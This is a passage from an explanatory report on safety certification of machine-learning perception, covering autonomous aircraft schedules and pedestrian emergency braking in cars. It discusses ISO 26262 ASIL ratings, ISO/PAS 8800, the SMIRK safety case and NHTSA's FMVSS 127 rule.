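The schedule has still slipped. In 2023 Reliable expected to reach the market in 18 to 24 months. UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation* reports that in October 2026 Rose again expected certification in 18 to 24 months. That moves the target from 2025 to 2028, and the first product will keep a pilot in the cockpit. Rose thinks moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years. The company has raised $380 million in total, so automation without learning is not cheap either. PilotEye's target slipped by at least two years, but PilotEye has a much narrower function, so comparing the delays does not show how much delay learning adds.

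Wisk is further from certification. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported on 1 December that no electric vertical take-off air taxi, piloted or not, had an FAA type certificate. Wisk's aircraft is in flight tests, and Archer Aviation expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of the year. Goldstein's *Wisk Sees Path To Autonomy Without Rule Changes* reports that Wisk has included its ground control system in its application. Even without rule changes, special conditions can supplement existing rules for a single design. Wisk said in March 2026 that its trial flights in Texas would help the FAA fill regulatory gaps in airworthiness and pilot certification.

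### Whether full autonomy needs learned perception

Developers of vision systems accept much of the case for conventional software. Mobility Engineering's *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), which presents Daedalean's view, says existing technology can perform most of the functions needed for full autonomy. It reserves machine learning for tasks that depend on a pilot's eyes, such as detecting traffic and finding a safe place to land. A developer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly says that machine learning enables tasks "we couldn't model analytically".

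Reliable's radar challenges the claim about traffic. The company expects the FAA to certify it by the end of 2027. Certification would show that an aircraft large enough to carry the radar doesn't need a learned vision system to detect others that send no signal. A camera might still be better for a light aircraft. The radar is a serious alternative, but the company has not yet proved its performance to the FAA's standard.

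Joby Aviation fitted a rival Caravan with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and flew it across the United States in stages in September 2026. New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* gives the distance as 5,148 km and reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls. Joby bought the system from Xwing, whose work included computer vision, according to Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*. Reliable also flew its Caravan with a remote pilot and a safety pilot that autumn, so both approaches can produce an impressive demonstration. Joby reports more than 800 automated flight hours. Even with no failures, those hours would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 270 hours, far from Rose's 100 million. Joby flew under an experimental certificate, so its flights do not show that its perception system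 could pass certification.

The claim about landing sites is harder to answer. None of the three designs offers a general way to choose an unprepared site, and the Caravan has only one engine. If the engine fails out of reach of an airport, a pilot on board looks for an open field. A database could store suitable fields along the route, but it would not show that one of them was flooded or full of people that day. A remote pilot could look at camera images if the link still worked. The case for learned vision is strongest when no human can choose the site, because the aircraft would then need to recognise a safe surface by itself.

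Choosing an emergency landing field may also be a case where a modest error rate is enough. Suppose an engine fails out of reach of an airport once in 100,000 hours, and a network then picks a dangerous field one time in 100. If the two are independent, both would happen together once in ten million hours. Developers could support the one-in-100 figure by testing the network on about 300 independent sites without a dangerous choice. In Europe, however, an applicant would still have to show that the function belongs at level C or below.

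## Pedestrian emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. To brake for pedestrians, the car has to recognise people, and carmakers generally use a camera and a neural network for this, often together with radar. Unlike most of the aircraft systems in the earlier cases, this technology is already widely used. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, as saying that automatic emergency braking is standard on almost all light vehicles.

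A simpler system could brake on radar alone. Radar measures distance and speed well but does not reliably distinguish a person from a traffic cone, so the designers would have to make the car brake for both or for neither. The learned component lets the car brake hard for the person only.

### How ISO 26262 derives an ASIL

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list how a function could malfunction, consider the driving situations in which this would matter, and rate each hazard on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes them:

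- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures whether the people involved can still prevent the harm.

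The standard uses a table to convert the three ratings into an ASIL, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals, and hazards rated zero on any scale, need only ordinary quality management. Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* gives the example of brakes failing at high speed, which could be ASIL D (3 + 4 + 3).

A hazard that could kill someone can therefore have a low ASIL if a driver can usually prevent the death.

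### Missed pedestrians and needless braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses two opposite failures of a prototype called SMIRK. Missing a pedestrian has very high severity but also very high controllability, because the driver can still brake. Braking hard for no reason ("ghost braking") has high severity, and the driver cannot counteract it.

They did not convert these ratings into ASILs. The table below does so with assumed numbers.

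| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, driver watching the road | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Missed pedestrian, driver relying on the system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Full ghost braking with a car close behind | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Ghost braking that lasts half a second | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | A |

Ghost braking gets a higher ASIL than missing a pedestrian, even though its assumed severity is lower, because cars often have traffic close behind and the driver behind may be unable to stop. Missing a pedestrian is rated ASIL A only while drivers keep watching the road, and the rating rises to ASIL C if they come to rely on the system.

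Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 20 metres apart, and the first brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² for no reason. It stops in 25 metres. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, so the second car needs 55 metres to stop but has only 45. If the first car instead brakes for half a second, it slows to 16 metres per second, and the gap is still 15 metres when the second driver reacts.

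A conventional component can enforce such a time limit without determining whether the pedestrian is real. ISO 26262 allows designers to divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent elements, so the limiter could take on most of the requirement concerning ghost braking, and the network could be developed to a lower integrity level. But the limit also applies when the pedestrian is real, and half a second of braking slows the car only from 72 to 58 km/h.

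Designers can also reduce ghost braking by raising the detection threshold, the confidence that the network must reach before its output counts as a pedestrian. A higher threshold makes the network miss more pedestrians, however. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448 to meet their limit on false detections, not their limit on misses. They allowed false detections in 0.1% of images and misses in up to 7%.

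Limits this unequal are reasonable because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car needs pedestrian braking once in 20 years, while its radar flags a harmless object 100 times a year. If the system wrongly brakes for 0.1% of those objects, it makes two needless stops for each emergency, even though it is right about 99.9% of harmless objects. (All of these rates except the 0.1% are invented, and applying a limit per image to whole objects is a simplification.)

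### Harm without a fault

A network can miss a person in dark clothes at night even when every part of the car works as designed. ISO 26262 is poorly suited to this problem because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers it as "safety of the intended functionality".

Engineers using ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a pedestrian's unusual posture. They verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. It covers most of a frozen network's dangerous errors, because they come from what the network learned rather than from a broken component.

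ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to them, so using a network does not change how engineers derive the ASIL. Its additions concern the evidence:

- a model of how errors in an AI system arise and lead to harm
- a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system
- a life cycle for data sets, including a safety analysis of the data
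- testing and safety analysis aimed at insufficient performance
- monitoring in service, with periodic review of the safety argument and a process for retraining

It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

ISO acknowledges that AI varies too widely and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own assurance argument. The document is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. A carmaker therefore has more freedom than an applicant to EASA, which refuses learned components at DAL A and B, but less guidance on how much evidence is enough. The guidance may also change, because ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

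### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK in a two-year Swedish project and published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. It works as follows:

1. Radar detects an object, and conventional software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
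3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed or stands still. There is no other traffic and so no vehicle behind the car, which means the safety case can include a count of needless stops but not how often they would cause a crash.

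The simulator produced all the data. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios, and five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, each appeared in 20. The team used different figures for training, internal testing and final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification. The verification set has 208,884 images but only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

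The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture of the detected object into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Because it learned to do this with the training images, a large error in the rebuilt picture suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK rejects. The team switched this check off for objects within ten metres because it was too unreliable at that range.

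| Requirement | Target | Detection network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With a threshold of 0.448, the detection network kept false detections within the limit on the development data but exceeded it on new figures and shapes. The autoencoder corrected this by removing 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct ones, about nine for every false detection removed.

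The study's breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that 2,546 of those rejections, or 92%, were images of the construction worker. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the images taken within 50 metres, where all the extra misses occurred. That puts his miss rate there at more than 8%, above the 7% limit. This is not visible in the 3.2% average, and the study does not discuss it. The autoencoder was trained without images of a construction worker, so it may have treated his clothing as unfamiliar.

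The team's "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" policy could make such errors worse. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. This works well if the object is a cone, but one wrong rejection of a real pedestrian before braking begins could prevent the car from braking at all. As with the landing system, the result for single images gives little indication of how often a whole encounter fails.

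The fourth requirement also has two versions. The written version requires that 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so at most 1% of runs may fail, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. The complete component failed in 2.3% of runs, which meets the limit used in the test but not the written one.

In the full simulation, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the speed at impact from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed before hitting them.

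SMIRK also never braked for a shape in 13 scenarios or in slightly varied versions of them. Even if all 26 runs were independent, the result would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated scenes contain only what was scripted, so the network never had to ignore dogs, road signs or shadows. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The team did not analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle or to a car with several assistance systems. Even with these gaps, the method they followed (AMLAS) required 34 pieces of evidence, and they describe the resulting safety case as considerable. A commercial system would need all of this evidence for night, rain, crowds and traffic.

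### The value in lives

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS 127, which requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

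NHTSA estimated that the standard would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. Pedestrian braking accounts for 238 of those deaths and 2,672 of the injuries. NHTSA put the cost at about $354 million a year, or $23 per vehicle, which is low because most cars already have the sensors. Even if we ignore the injuries, the cost is about $1 million per death prevented.

These figures are projections of the improvement over the systems that cars would have had anyway. They do not isolate the value of machine learning, because the standard specifies only performance and carmakers choose the technology.

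In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that in real traffic, cars with pedestrian braking had pedestrian crash rates about 27% lower than cars without it. She found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night. This is a serious limitation, because more than three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in poor light, according to an NHTSA analysis reported in *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), an article on the Russian motoring site 110km.ru. Restricting SMIRK to clear daylight made its safety case manageable, but it also excludes most of the deaths that such a system could prevent.

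Evidence on needless braking is weaker. The NHTSA standard includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked vehicles. These tests can reveal gross faults but provide little evidence about an error that occurs once in several years of driving. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Complaints do not give a failure rate because many drivers never complain. Results for heavy trucks also may not apply to cars.

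The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, said that the standard would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. It challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings by one model year.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, 2026).

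Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. By NHTSA's estimate, the standard's full benefit over two years would be 724 lives saved, though many cars sold in those years may meet part of the standard anyway. The case for the delay is that without it, carmakers might meet the tests with systems that brake too readily. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* says that the agency is open to evidence that unexpected braking is a significant danger.

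### Whether net benefit is enough

The net-benefit argument is that people should use a system that prevents more harm than it causes, because refusing it leads to more deaths. Suppose all of America's roughly 280 million light vehicles met FMVSS 127 and this prevented 362 deaths a year. If one ghost braking in 10,000 killed someone (an invented figure), 3.6 million extra ghost brakings a year would cancel the benefit, or one per vehicle every 77 years.

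At 400 hours of driving a year, that is one in about 31,000 hours. By the 3/T calculation, testers could show a lower rate by driving 93,000 hours without a needless stop, which would take a hundred cars about four months at eight hours a day. Carmakers can therefore test for net benefit before they sell a system. Such testing is rarely possible for the failure rates that aviation requires.

But a net benefit does not excuse failures that the maker could have avoided. Suppose one version of a system saves 300 people and kills 50, and a cheap correction would reduce the deaths it causes to 10. Both versions save more people than they kill, but selling the first would be indefensible. The proper comparison is with both a car that has no system and the best system the maker could reasonably have built.

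The balance also does not show who bears the harm. Ghost braking may injure a motorcyclist behind the car who never chose the system. One reply is that pedestrians also did not choose it but benefit from it, and that most people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians. This is persuasive when the risks are spread widely, but less so when they fall on the same group every time. SMIRK's construction worker would be no worse off than without the system as long as drivers stayed alert. If drivers relied on the system, road workers could face more danger while other pedestrians faced less.

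The car standards require more than a net benefit. According to ISO, the aim of an assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 is to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". If a maker could cheaply prevent a cause of ghost braking but did not, it would struggle to call the remaining risk reasonable, even if its cars had saved many pedestrians.

In aviation, the safety target is a constraint. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles against performance tests such as those in FMVSS 127, which the regulator justifies by comparing total benefits with total costs. No comparable rule requires carmakers to prove a failure rate per hour for the network.

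The looser approach is easier to defend for pedestrian braking than for most aircraft functions, because a driver is already responsible for braking and a car that stops needlessly is usually safer than an aircraft that turns the wrong way. Experience also accumulates quickly. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, take 27 days to reach the 30 million hours that are the minimum for claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. However, those hours count as evidence only if somebody records the failures, and a failure to detect a pedestrian can look like a driver's mistake in crash statistics.
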